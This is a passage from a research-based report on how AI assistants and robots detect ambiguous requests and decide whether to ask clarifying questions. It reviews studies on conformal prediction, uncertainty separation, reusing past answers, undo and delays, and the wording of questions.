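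Zhang and Choi tested Intent-Sim with GPT-3 and two Llama 2 models, letting the system ask about only 10% of cases. Choosing those cases at random would capture about 10% of the improvement available from asking about all of them. Intent-Sim captured between 6% and 24%, and did better than random in five of six combinations of model and task. It was weaker at distinguishing cases that a question would improve from those it wouldn't. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly 50% to 63% of the time, where chance is 50%. Zhang and Choi attribute part of this to the ten samples, because many requests end up with exactly the same split.

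Some related methods write several clarified versions of a request, answer each one and compare the answers. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, argue that the answers are unnecessary and can mislead. A model that knows little about a topic may give the same guess for two different readings, which hides the ambiguity. It may also answer two wordings of the same reading differently, which makes the request seem more ambiguous than it is. Their method lists the interpretations, merges those that mean the same and, in one version, estimates how likely each is. Averaged over three benchmarks, it ranked an ambiguous request above a clear one 63.3% of the time, against 60.9% for the best method that compared answers, and it produced 4 to 26 times less text. Asking the model how ambiguous a request was did worse, at about 58%, but took even less computation.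 None of these methods is accurate enough for a designer to rely on its score alone.

A method that ignores the answers can flag ambiguity that makes no difference to what a system should do. Nahum and colleagues give the example of the world's tallest building, which may be the same whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. Their method counts the question as ambiguous because the difference could matter later in the conversation. An assistant with a single task should merge readings that lead to the same action before it measures how much the readings vary. For example, it could compare the addresses it would mail.

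Sampling cannot reveal a reading that the model doesn't know about. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film, but a model that knows only one of the films will find only one answer. The paper distinguishes "world ambiguity", all the alternatives that the question allows, from "model ambiguity", those that the model knows and can answer. Larger models generally knew more of the alternatives, but even the best one fell well short of the full number.

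The CircleClar method checks each candidate answer by having the model write a question that should lead only to that answer, then answer the question several times. It keeps the candidate if the same answer reliably comes back. In seven of twelve tests, it recovered the set of valid answers better than the comparison methods. The check removes invented readings but can't supply missing ones, which have to come from another source, such as the address book.

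### Conformal prediction

Both of these methods still require the designer to choose a cut-off. Conformal prediction calculates one from past cases whose correct answers are known. Ren and colleagues introduced it for robots that follow plain-language instructions, in a system called KnowNo. A typical problem is the instruction "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter.

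KnowNo first has a language model write four possible next actions, labeled A to D, and adds E for "an option not listed here". It then prompts the model to choose a letter and uses the model's probability for each letter as that option's score. Since the model scores only the letter, the length of an option's description doesn't affect its score.

To set the cut-off, the researchers collected 400 example situations and marked the correct option in each, which took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks. They then looked at the score the model had given each correct option. With *N* examples and an allowed error rate of *ε*, the designer sorts these scores from highest to lowest and uses the one at position (*N* + 1) × (1 − *ε*), rounded up, as the cut-off. If the robot should succeed in at least 85% of new cases, the position is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, which rounds up to 341. If the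 341st score is 0.2, the cut-off is 0.2, and the correct option reached it in at least 341 of the 400 examples. Ren and colleagues also adjusted the calculation to allow for an unlucky choice of examples.

In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.2. If the scores are 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, two options remain and the robot asks the person to choose between them. If one option scores 0.85, the others share the remaining 0.15, so none of them can reach the cut-off and the robot acts on that option. In the rare case that a higher cut-off leaves no options, the robot also asks for help.

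The correct option is guaranteed to remain in at least 85% of new cases, however badly calibrated the model's scores are. A worse model leaves more options, so the robot asks more often. The guarantee requires the new cases and the calibration examples to be independent draws from the same distribution. For the robot to finish the task, the person must also answer correctly, and the robot must be able to see the objects and carry out the action. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (2026) criticizes the assumption that the person will answer correctly, and chooses questions partly for how easy they are to answer.

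The 85% is an average over all cases. A robot could reach it by succeeding in 95% of simple tasks and 75% of difficult ones, if it met equal numbers of both. With a cut-off of 0.2, the robot asks a question when its options score 0.75 and 0.25, but not when they score 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, even though its best guess is less likely to be right in the second case. The method also ignores how harmful a mistake would be, so the same cut-off applies whether the mistake spills some water or sets fire to the microwave. A designer can set separate targets for harmless and dangerous actions, but each target then needs its own calibration examples.

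Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a real robot in an office kitchen. The robot chose the right plan in 87% of tasks and asked for help in 67%. A simpler rule, which adds up the model's scores until they pass a set total, needed help in 81% of tasks to get equally good plans. Without help, the robot chose the right plan in only 62% of tasks. In a second experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences. With a target of 75% success, it asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. The researchers had made many of these tasks ambiguous on purpose, so a robot in ordinary use might ask less. Still, a system can meet its guarantee while asking far more often than people would accept.

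Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, tried to reduce the number of questions by training the model itself. The training penalizes the model when a wrong action survives the cut-off along with the correct one. They recalculate the cut-off regularly during training, because the scores change as the model learns. In a simulated grid world, the trained model needed less help than models trained in other ways, and the usual calibration after training preserved the guarantee.

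Other tests have been less favorable. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks, one ambiguous and one clear in each pair. By its criteria, a good robot asks about preferences, such as whether to use a glass or ceramic mug, but seldom about common sense, such as which appliance toasts bread. KnowNo and two other conformal methods all performed poorly on the tasks, with models ranging from GPT-3.5 to Llama 3. The paper concludes that the models' internal probabilities are probably a poor measure of uncertainty. The conformal guarantee covers only how often the correct option remains among the robot's candidates, so a robot can meet it and still ask about the wrong things.

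The assumption that new cases resemble old ones can fail even when users' requests haven't changed. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied only the temperature, which controls how strongly a model favors its top choice, and the numerical precision, which companies often reduce to save memory. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions with a target of 90%, the method kept the correct answer in 90.2% of cases when the settings matched those used for calibration. With mismatched settings, this fell to 63.9% on average across eight small models, and to 50.8% for the worst mismatches. Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the top option, so a correct option in second place can drop below a cut-off it would have passed before.

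The size of the effect varied widely between models and datasets, so a team can't apply a standard correction. The team can either recalibrate after every change of settings, or calibrate under all the settings it might use and keep the most cautious cut-off, which makes the system ask more questions.

Changing conditions can also make a system too cautious. *Green SARC* (2026) predicts the costs of running AI agents. Its limit, calibrated on short conversations, covered 98.8% of long ones instead of the intended 90%, and continual updating brought coverage back to 90.0%. To update its cut-off this way, an assistant must find out afterwards which reading was correct, and it often won't find out for requests it acted on without asking.

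### What the person wants and how to do it

When three options survive the cut-off, the system still can't distinguish an unclear request from a hard task. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists successors to KnowNo that separate these two causes. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes between ambiguous input, gaps in the model's knowledge, and randomness in how it produces text.

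Distinguishing an ambiguous request from a gap in the model's knowledge matters because the user can clear up the first but usually can't fill the second. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) confirmed the difference by measuring a model's uncertainty before and after each question was clarified. Uncertainty fell most for ambiguous questions and least when the model lacked knowledge. In one of the tests on knowledge gaps, it fell by only about a fifth.

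Matsnev built this separation into an agent's instructions. Before each action, the agent rates its "request uncertainty" from 0 if the goal is fully specified to 1 if critical details are missing. A value of 0.5 means that the user probably has a preference they didn't mention. The agent separately rates its confidence in its chosen action. If request uncertainty is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask for clarification, however confident it is in the action.

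The test used online shopping and household tasks. Matsnev removed details, such as the color of a shirt or where to put a mug, from half of them. If the agent asked about an incomplete task, it received the full instruction. Two other versions of the agent stated only one confidence number, and one of them kept a record of its earlier numbers. All three versions were told to ask if the goal was ambiguous. Matsnev scored them by F1, which combines the share of questions that were about incomplete tasks with the share of incomplete tasks that the agent asked about. The table gives averages over five models and includes, for comparison, an agent that always asks.

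| Version of the agent | Household tasks: F1 | Household tasks: correct decisions | Shopping: F1 | Shopping: correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One confidence number | 0.39 | 58% | 0.18 | 32% |
| One number, with a record of earlier ones | 0.50 | 63% | 0.21 | 29% |
| Request uncertainty kept separate | 0.68 | 68% | 0.46 | 49% |
| Always asks | 0.67 | 50% | 0.67 | 50% |

On household tasks, separating the two kinds of uncertainty raised F1 by 73% over the single number and by 36% over the version with a record. The improvement is real, but the other versions were weak. An agent that always asks would have had almost the same F1 on household tasks and a higher one in shopping. The share of correct decisions is a fairer measure because it counts every needless question as an error. By that measure, separating the two kinds of uncertainty was clearly better than always asking on household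 tasks, but no better than a coin toss in shopping.

The right cut-off also differed from model to model. When Matsnev raised it from 0.5 to 0.75 on household tasks, GPT-5.1 went from asking about 48% of incomplete tasks to asking about 4%, while the F1 of DeepSeek-v3.2-exp rose from 0.72 to 0.88. A team that switches models therefore has to set the cut-off again.

Matsnev also found that agents completed slightly fewer tasks when they had more to report about their uncertainty. Average success fell from 28.6% with the simplest instructions to 27.0% when agents had to report separate numbers. Matsnev attributes this to agents spending their reasoning on whether the goal was clear instead of on the task. With about 2,500 attempts per version, the 1.6-point difference could also be chance. The drop was larger for GPT-5.1 on copies of real websites, from 32.1% to 19.2%, but that comparison used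 only 100 tasks per version.

### Recognizing ambiguity without asking about it

A model that can detect ambiguity may still not act on it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, of which human annotators had marked 575 as ambiguous and 425 as clear. In one setting, each model had to say whether the question was ambiguous. In the other, it had to answer the question, and another model checked whether the response contained a clarifying question. The results for six of the models show the difference between recognizing ambiguity and asking about it.

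| Model | Judged ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Judged ambiguous: clear questions | Asked for clarification: ambiguous questions | Asked for clarification: clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
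| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

Apart from GPT-4, all ten models recognized more than half of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them. When they had to answer the questions, none asked for clarification on more than 4.9% of them. Models asked even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate falling from 2.3% to 0.3%. The passages improved the models' answers, but the models couldn't tell from them which meaning the user had in mind.

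Su and Cardie attribute the gap to training that rewards models for answering. The experiment may also account for some of it, because the instructions told the models to answer in one setting and to look for ambiguity in the other. Answering a trivia question at once may also be reasonable, since misreading it does little harm. All ten models are more than a year old, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how current models behave.

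If a model asked whenever it judged a question to be ambiguous, it would also ask about many clear questions, as the second column of the table shows. GPT-4o would have asked about 80% of the ambiguous questions and 62% of the clear ones. Qwen2.5-14B called both kinds ambiguous at nearly the same rate, so its apparent recognition of ambiguity mostly reflected a tendency to call questions ambiguous. Claude 3.5 Sonnet separated them best, but would still have asked about three in ten clear questions.

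A designer can have the system check for multiple readings in a separate step before the model answers, so that the model's tendency to answer doesn't override the check. That step should produce a list of specific readings and their probabilities instead of a yes or no. The system can then use the list to decide whether a question is worth asking. The designer should test the step on clear requests as well as ambiguous ones, because a system that always asks would get a perfect score on ambiguous requests alone.

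## Ways to proceed without asking

A system that finds two interpretations of a request can often proceed without asking. The safest way is to settle the meaning from records it already has access to, including the user's earlier answers. If the records don't settle it, the system can do only the part of the work that suits every interpretation, or prepare everything and leave the last step to the user. Acting on a guess is the last resort, because the user then has to catch any mistake.

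### Looking for the missing context

Before asking which Chris should get the contract, the office assistant can check who has worked on it. If Chris Patel commented on the last two drafts and Chris Moreno has never received one, the user probably means Patel. The search takes none of the user's time, but it can only find what somebody has recorded.

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests phone agents on this limit. It runs on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps and 3,051 past events from the life of one invented user. Each of the 130 tasks leaves out details, and each missing detail is either settled by the history or known only to the user. For "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", past reservations identify the restaurant, but the time and party size depend on the occasion. The agent can ask a simulated user questions.

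The best of the seven agents, Claude Opus 5, carried out 91.6% of the required operations but got everything right in 47.7% of the tasks. On average, it got right 76% of the details it could determine from the history and 51% of those that only the user knew. It asked for fewer than half of the details it needed from the user, and about a third of what it asked for was unnecessary. When the researchers added a separate clarification phase, agents asked more and completed more tasks, but more of their questions were unnecessary.

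The agents were therefore better at using the history than at recognizing what was missing from it. Real records are also messier than these, because experts revised the invented history wherever the evidence for a preference was weak or mixed, until the preference was clear. Habits also change, and ten of the tasks test this, for example with a traveler who used to choose window seats but has lately chosen the aisle. A designer can require the agent to point to a specific, recent record before it fills in a detail. If the agent can't find one, it should move on to another option.

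### Reusing an earlier answer

The best evidence on reusing answers comes from Android phones. Android's prompts ask users for approval rather than clarification, but they raise the same problem of when an old answer still applies.

Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, gave 36 people modified phones for a week and logged every use of a protected resource. Apps made 213 sensitive requests per person per hour, such as reading the phone's location or text messages. Nobody could answer that many prompts, but allowing every request was also wrong, because participants wanted to block 35% of the 423 requests they reviewed using screenshots.

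Apple's phones already asked once per app and kept the answer. Wijesekera and colleagues objected that a user may allow a request that makes sense at the time and then be surprised when the app keeps using the data in the background. They tried to predict which requests each person would block. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their predictor scored 0.7 when the screen was on and 0.8 when it was off.

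*The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017) improved on this in a study of 131 people, who took part for 32 days on average. About once a day, the phone described a request an app had just made and asked whether the person would have allowed it. By then Android also asked once for each combination of app and type of data. The researchers calculated that reusing those first answers would have been wrong 15.4% of the time for the median participant, after about 12 prompts.

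Their first classifier halved the error rate to 7.8%. It took into account whether the app was visible and how often the person had refused similar requests, but it needed 24 prompts. The final version started from other people's decisions and asked a new user only about the first occurrence of each new situation. Its error rate was 3.2% after 12 prompts, and for the average user it reached its best accuracy after only about nine. When the classifier's confidence was low, the phone could ask the user.

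In that study, people's answers had no effect on the apps. In *Contextualizing Privacy Decisions for Better Prediction (and Protection)*, Wijesekera, Reardon and colleagues (2018) ran the predictor on 37 people's phones for a week and enforced its decisions, so an app that was refused the microphone received a recording of whale song instead. The predictor matched people's own answers 90% of the time, compared with 80% for reusing the first answer, and used 12 prompts instead of a median of 15. A version the researchers later ran on a computer reached 95%. The predictor still helped in live use, but it cut the error rate by half, compared with four fifths in the earlier study.

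### How far one answer should extend

The 2017 data also show the effect of reusing answers more or less widely. For instance, a phone that asks once for each type of data applies the user's answer about location to every app. The last column covers the 47% of participants whose answers varied with the situation.

| The phone asks once for each | Prompts per person | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users whose answers varied |
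|---|---|---|---|
| State of the app (visible or hidden) | 2.0 | 81.5% | 52.3% |
| Type of data | 3.8 | 82.1% | 58.0% |
| App | 9.1 | 83.3% | 64.3% |
| App and type of data | 12.3 | 84.6% | 64.5% |
| App, type of data and state | 15.8 | 83.3% | 64.3% |

Across all users, the number of prompts makes little difference, because 53% of participants allowed or refused nearly everything, so almost any one of their answers predicts the others. For the rest, whose answers varied, the broadest rule was barely better than chance, and the narrower rules still got about a third of decisions wrong. Asking more often wasn't enough without a model of what each person's answers depended on.

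For an office assistant, the cost formula gives a limit. Suppose an old answer has a probability *d* of not fitting the new request. Reusing it loses *d* × *L* on average, while asking again loses *c* + *e* × *L*, so reuse is better when

*d* < *c*/*L* + *e*.

If a question costs $1, a wrong reading costs $20 and users answer wrongly 2% of the time, an assistant should reuse a stored answer only when the chance that it is wrong is below 7%. It should ask again if its stored answers are wrong as often as Android's first answers were, but not if they are as accurate as the final classifier. If a wrong reading costs $5,000, the limit falls to 2.02%, so a stored answer has to be about as reliable as a new one.

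The answer "Patel" can therefore cover the next draft of the same contract, but not a lunch invitation to Chris. The assistant should store the circumstances along with the answer and show the user which later decisions the answer will cover. In the 2018 study, 31% of participants didn't know that their answer to an Android prompt covered all later uses. An "always" option makes the scope explicit, although some people will choose it just to stop the prompts.

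Assistants with long-term memory are still bad at learning how a user wants to be helped, including when to ask, when to confirm and when to act alone. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Bother Me Again?* with four simulated users modeled on characters from television comedies. Each user had 99 sessions spread over four months. The users never stated their preferences as settings and only reacted to what the assistant did. Some preferences differed between work and private life.

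Afterwards, assistants without memory chose the right setting 49.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% by chance. A notes file that the model read in full raised this to 59.2%. Three systems that searched stored conversations for relevant passages stayed at about 50%, because they found what had happened in earlier sessions but seldom how the user had reacted to it. In a sample of cases, these systems gave the model a usable preference in 7 of 334, while the file did so in 60 of 111. Models given the correct preference directly chose the right setting almost every time.

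The notes file also caused assistants to apply preferences too broadly. When a user wanted different things at work and in private, assistants with the file got both right 14.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% for assistants with no memory. One user had asked in a personal conversation to take one task at a time. The file recorded this as a general rule, and the assistant wrongly applied it at work. Even when an agent detects a preference, it may not act on it. In *Leto* (2026), agents followed preferences they had detected in 64% of cases, compared with 32% to 56% with other memory systems.

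### Doing less and leaving a draft

When a message didn't give a clear date, the scheduling assistant LookOut opened the calendar to the week the message seemed to refer to, and the user picked the day. Horvitz describes this as "doing less" but doing it correctly.

An assistant that does a smaller task instead of asking must choose one that is right under every likely reading of the request. If a colleague writes "next Friday" and could mean either of two weeks, showing the user one week of the calendar is still a guess. Showing the whole month would cover both weeks but leave the user more to do. Sometimes the possible readings have no useful task in common. If a user says "delete the old version" and there are two candidates, the assistant can list both files, but that is hardly better than asking.

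When LookOut could work out a date and time, it filled in an appointment and left the user to edit and save it. Horvitz points out that even a wrong guess took the user to roughly the right place in the calendar. A draft like this saves work if the user checks it and checking is quicker than writing it. A ready-to-send message to Moreno is in effect an approval prompt, with the same risk of a careless click, so the assistant should leave a field blank when it is unsure what to enter.

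A draft also has no effect until the user comes back to it. If a contract is due at five o'clock and the user is in a meeting then, the contract will be late even if the draft is perfect.

### Acting after a delay

A system can wait for a set time, then proceed unless the user cancels. Git, a program for tracking versions of code, can do this when a user mistypes a command. By default, it suggests the command the user probably meant and stops. Users can instead set it to ask for confirmation, run the command after a delay, run it immediately or make no suggestion. Git runs a command without asking only if exactly one valid command is similar. For "git dm", which is close to both "am" and "rm", it only lists the two.

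Git's autocorrect delay shows how a small design mistake can make a safeguard useless. According to Chacon, in *Why is Git Autocorrect too fast for Formula One drivers?*, the setting began in 2008 as a switch, with 1 meaning "on". Git's maintainer, Junio Hamano, asked for the value to be a delay in tenths of a second instead, so that he would have a chance to cancel. Users who later entered 1 to turn the feature on got a delay of a tenth of a second. That was too short for a programmer who typed "git pushy" to read the warning, decide whether "push" was right and stop it. Chacon wrote a fix, and since version 2.49 Git has run the corrected command immediately when the value is 1, which changes little in practice.

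Someone must be present during the delay, and it must be long enough for them to notice the message, read it and react. When the user has set Git to ask for confirmation, it first checks whether anyone is at the terminal. If no one is, it neither asks nor runs the command. A countdown needs the same check, because if nobody sees it, the mistake still happens after the delay. An office assistant could hold the mail to Patel for ten minutes and notify the user, but it can't tell whether silence means that the user agrees or hasn't seen the notification.

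### Acting so that the user can undo it

Undo gives people more time to react, but it works for fewer actions than designers tend to assume. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for restoring things exactly. Someone must have saved the earlier state in full, whoever performs the undo must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. Emailing a contract to a supplier breaks the last condition as soon as the message arrives, even if the recipient hasn't opened it, and deleting it afterwards doesn't help.

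Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 agent tools into five classes and put 115 in the least reversible one. These labels are drafts, and the true number may be higher. Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels with AI assistance and rated 67 tools as less reversible than the draft did, and only six as more reversible. Designers also can't count on agent software to provide an undo. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some way to roll back changes in only 27 of 435 works, and ways to reverse outside effects such as payments were even rarer.

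Restoring a saved copy can itself cause damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file, another writer then changed it, and restoring the original erased the other writer's work. A method that merged the versions kept that work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but when they overlapped, the method stopped and left the conflict unresolved.

Undo also depends on the user noticing the mistake. Suppose the assistant sends a link to the contract instead of the file, and the user can cancel the link before the recipient opens it. Canceling costs $2 of effort, and if the wrong Chris opens the contract, the harm is $200. If the user notices in time with probability 0.95, the cost of a wrong reading is

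*L* = 0.95 × $2 + 0.05 × $200 = $11.90.

In the earlier example, the assistant was 90% sure, a question cost $1, and 2% of answers were wrong, so asking was worthwhile only if *L* was above $12.50. Here *L* is below that, so acting is slightly better. If the probability of noticing falls to 0.90, *L* rises to $21.80 and asking is better.

| Chance of noticing in time | *L* | Expected loss from acting | Expected loss from asking |
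|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | $3.98 | $0.40 | $1.08 |
| 95% | $11.90 | $1.19 | $1.24 |
| 90% | $21.80 | $2.18 | $1.44 |
| 50% | $101.00 | $10.10 | $3.02 |

The break-even point is just under 95%. If the harm were $5,000 instead of $200, the user would have to catch 99.8% of the mistakes. Few teams know what share of mistakes their own users catch, and an undo button may be of little use to users who have already moved on to other work. A team can estimate this share by auditing requests that the system handled without asking and counting how many of the wrong readings users reversed before any harm was done.

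### Acting and stating the assumption

The system can make mistakes easier to notice by stating what it assumed, as in "I sent the link to Chris Patel in legal." This works best when the result is an answer or a document that the user will read anyway.

In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with asking, using three sets of ambiguous requests: trivia questions (AmbigQA), questions to a database (Ambrosia) and requests for charts (nvBench 2.0). For the trivia questions, they told the model to state any assumptions it made. If asked who chairs the African Union Commission, for example, the model could give a name and the date of its information. The instructions for the other two sets ruled out explanations, so only the trivia results are evidence about stating assumptions.

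The simulated user has a short list of preferences that together pick out one reading. If the model gives an answer that conflicts with the list, the user names the preferences it got wrong. If the model asks a question, the user states the relevant preference if it is on the list, and otherwise tells the model to use its best judgment. The conversation ends when the answer fits the list, or after ten turns.

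Dutta and colleagues counted three signs that a real user would be dissatisfied. A wrong assumption is one the user had to correct about a preference the model hadn't asked about. A repeated question is about something the model had already asked or the user had already settled. An irrelevant question is about something on which the user has no preference, and it counts for less early in the conversation, when many interpretations are still possible. A conversation with none of the three is "clean".

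The table gives the results for GPT-5.4 with no guidance on ambiguity, with an instruction to clarify everything before answering, and with an optimized prompt. All figures except those in the last column are averages per conversation.

| Requests and instructions | Turns | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Clean conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia: no guidance | 1.90 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8% |
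| Trivia: always clarify | 4.20 | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6% |
| Trivia: optimized prompt | 2.10 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5% |
| Database: no guidance | 1.84 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 36.0% |
| Database: always clarify | 3.33 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 1.64 | 17.4% |
| Database: optimized prompt | 2.00 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 44.8% |
| Charts: no guidance | 1.83 | 1.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 19.9% |
| Charts: always clarify | 2.30 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 29.6% |
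| Charts: optimized prompt | 2.05 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 32.0% |

On trivia questions, always clarifying cut wrong assumptions by about two thirds but more than doubled the conversation's length, and the model repeated itself nearly twice per conversation. The final answers were no better: 59.8% were correct, compared with 63.5% without guidance. For charts, always clarifying added only half a turn and made more conversations clean. Dutta and colleagues explain that the data table limits what a chart request can mean, while a trivia question can be ambiguous in many more ways.

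To write the optimized prompt, they had a coding assistant review 600 conversations from the other two conditions for recurring mistakes, which led to eight rules. Some encourage questions by telling the model to ask when a request could have either a well-known meaning or a less common one, and to raise all open points in one turn. Others limit questions, for example by telling the model to follow established conventions and treat every answer as final. The prompt produced the most clean conversations on all three sets, but most of the improvement over no guidance came from a modest drop in wrong assumptions, and more than half of the conversations still had at least one problem.

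The test understates how often a good guess would succeed in ordinary use, where some readings of a question are far more common than others. Dutta and colleagues turned the 1,142 trivia questions into 3,649 conversations, one for each possible reading, and counted them all equally. A model that always gives the same answer to a question can therefore be right the first time in only about 31% of them, which is almost exactly the share of conversations that were clean without guidance.

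In other respects, the test makes both strategies look better than they might be in practice. Every request was ambiguous, and both the "always clarify" prompt and the optimized one included that information, so the results don't show how many needless questions these prompts would cause on clear requests. The researchers acknowledge that no real users took part. The simulated user checked every answer against its list and always noticed and corrected a wrong one. It would have done so whether or not the model stated its assumption, so the experiment can't show how much the statement helps a person who is reading quickly.

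## Wording and timing the question

When an assistant can't find the intended meaning in its records and a wrong guess would do too much harm, it has to ask the user. A badly worded question takes longer to answer and leads to more wrong answers. If the timing is bad, the question breaks the user's concentration or comes after the assistant has already done much of the work wrong.

### Open questions, options and confirmations

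The assistant can word its question about the two Chrises in three ways.

| Form | Example | What the user has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | "Who should get the contract?" | Work out what is unclear and type an answer | The answer may be ambiguous too |
| Choice among options | "Chris Patel in legal or Chris Moreno at the supplier?" | Recognize the right option | The right option may be missing |
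| Yes-or-no confirmation | "Did you mean Chris Patel?" | Check the assistant's guess | Users may say yes without thinking of Moreno |

Researchers have mostly compared useful questions with useless ones rather than different forms of question, so the choice of form rests largely on reasoning, not evidence. An assistant has to ask an open question when it can't list the possible meanings of a request, such as "make the contract friendlier". When it knows of two to four possible meanings, a list is usually better, because recognizing an option, such as a person's name, takes less effort than describing it.

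Asking the user to confirm a guess is quick if the guess is right, but a "no" may lead to another question. Suppose there are three possible recipients, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Confirming them one at a time takes 1.5 questions on average, while a list always takes one. If the best guess is 95% likely, one confirmation will nearly always be enough. But at that confidence, a question is worth asking only if a mistake would be very serious, and then a careless "yes" does the most harm. Confirmations make more sense in speech, where the user would have to remember every option on a list.

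### Writing the options

The number of options seems to matter less than what they contain. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) examined how often people clicked on clarifying questions in a web search engine. Among questions with more than two options, the number of options made little difference. When the engine asked which version of Windows people were looking for, "Windows 10" got over ten times as many clicks as the other versions. If a product's log shows a similar pattern, the system could assume the popular answer and tell the user it has done so.

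Questions specific to the request attract more users than general ones, according to the survey *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022). *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) found that longer questions, and those about one aspect of a topic, tended to be more useful to searchers.

Microsoft advises keeping small sets of options in a fixed order and putting the most likely option first in large sets, without accounting for how much harm each option could do. In the earlier example where Patel was 90% likely, asking had an expected loss of $91.10, nearly all of it from users who meant Patel but carelessly picked Moreno. Suppose listing Patel first cuts that mistake from 2% to 0.5% but raises the opposite mistake to 5%. The expected loss of asking falls to $23.75, which is still more than the $5 expected loss of mailing Patel without asking.

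The list also needs an option such as "someone else", because the user may have meant a third Chris who isn't in the address book. Without it, a user in a hurry may pick the closest wrong answer. The assistant should record how often people choose this option, since frequent use shows that its lists are leaving out what users mean.

Users also need to know what will happen if they don't answer. DWIM's automatic "yes" would be too risky for the contract, so the assistant should do nothing irreversible and tell the user that the message is waiting and when any deadline falls.

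Grouping questions reduces interruptions. If breaking off from other work costs a user 80 cents, and reading and answering each question costs 20 cents, two questions cost $1.20 together and $2 separately. Grouping also lets the assistant judge the questions jointly. When a job needs both the right Chris and the right draft, asking about both may be worthwhile even if asking about either one alone is not. The assistant should still ask separately when one answer could make another question unnecessary. For instance, it needs to ask about removing the private comments only if the contract is going to the supplier.

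A poor version of the contract question would be "Your request is ambiguous. Please clarify what you mean by Chris." The user has to guess what the problem is and may reply "Chris from the contract meeting", which could be either man. A better version is:

> Which Chris should get the draft contract?
>
> - Chris Patel, legal department
> - Chris Moreno, at the supplier (the draft still contains your company's private comments)
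> - Someone else
>
> The message stays in your drafts folder until you choose.

The job descriptions distinguish two people with the same first name, and the warning is next to the option it concerns. A user who does want to send the contract to Moreno may have forgotten about the comments, so the warning helps even when the assistant has understood the request.

### How good and bad questions affected searchers

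In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues tested what happens when a search engine's clarifying questions vary in quality. They gave 89 people tasks such as collecting information for a vacation in Bellevue, Washington. Some participants had an ordinary search page. Others saw a question at the top, with up to five answers, and could click an answer or ignore it. Experts wrote the questions and rated their quality, and the researchers kept only those that users in a pilot study rated the same way as the experts.

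A good question asked which Bellevue the user was interested in and listed five places, including the city in Washington. A poor one asked what the user wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York, which was based on a wrong reading. An office assistant would make the same mistake by asking which of Moreno's addresses to use when the user meant Patel. One of the middling questions asked the user to confirm a wrong guess, Bellevue in Nebraska, but offered the right city in the "no" answer. Participants clicked an answer to 26% of the poor questions, 66% of the middling ones and 63% of the good ones.

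The table compares sessions without questions to sessions in which the page showed questions of only one quality level. Correct results are relevant pages that the participant bookmarked.

| Questions shown | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Rated the system helpful | Correct results per session | Session length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 25% | 1.86 | 67 seconds |
| Poor only | 3.00 | 22% | 2.17 | 69 seconds |
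| Middling only | 3.63 | 50% | 1.58 | 56 seconds |
| Good only | 3.65 | 72% | 2.96 | 90 seconds |

Poor questions left people less satisfied than no questions, although people found slightly more correct results. Good questions raised both satisfaction and the number of correct results, but sessions took about a third longer. Zou and colleagues mark none of these differences as statistically significant and used only four search tasks, so the size of each effect is uncertain.

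Average satisfaction was also lower in sessions where a good question followed a poor one (3.04) than in those where it followed another good one (3.33). This is a reason to leave out a system's first question when it may be poor.

An earlier and larger study, *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023), supports the main finding. Good questions improved searchers' performance and satisfaction, while poor and middling ones did harm. The harm from middling questions conflicts with the 3.63 in the table. The results agree about good and poor questions, but they don't show how good a question has to be before asking it is better than not asking.

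People can tolerate many questions when answering them is the main activity. In a product-search experiment, *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), participants were willing to answer 11 to 21 questions on average, and between 66% and 84% of them found the system helpful. Some gave up because they were tired or the questions were irrelevant. These figures are weak evidence of how many questions a person would accept in the middle of other work.

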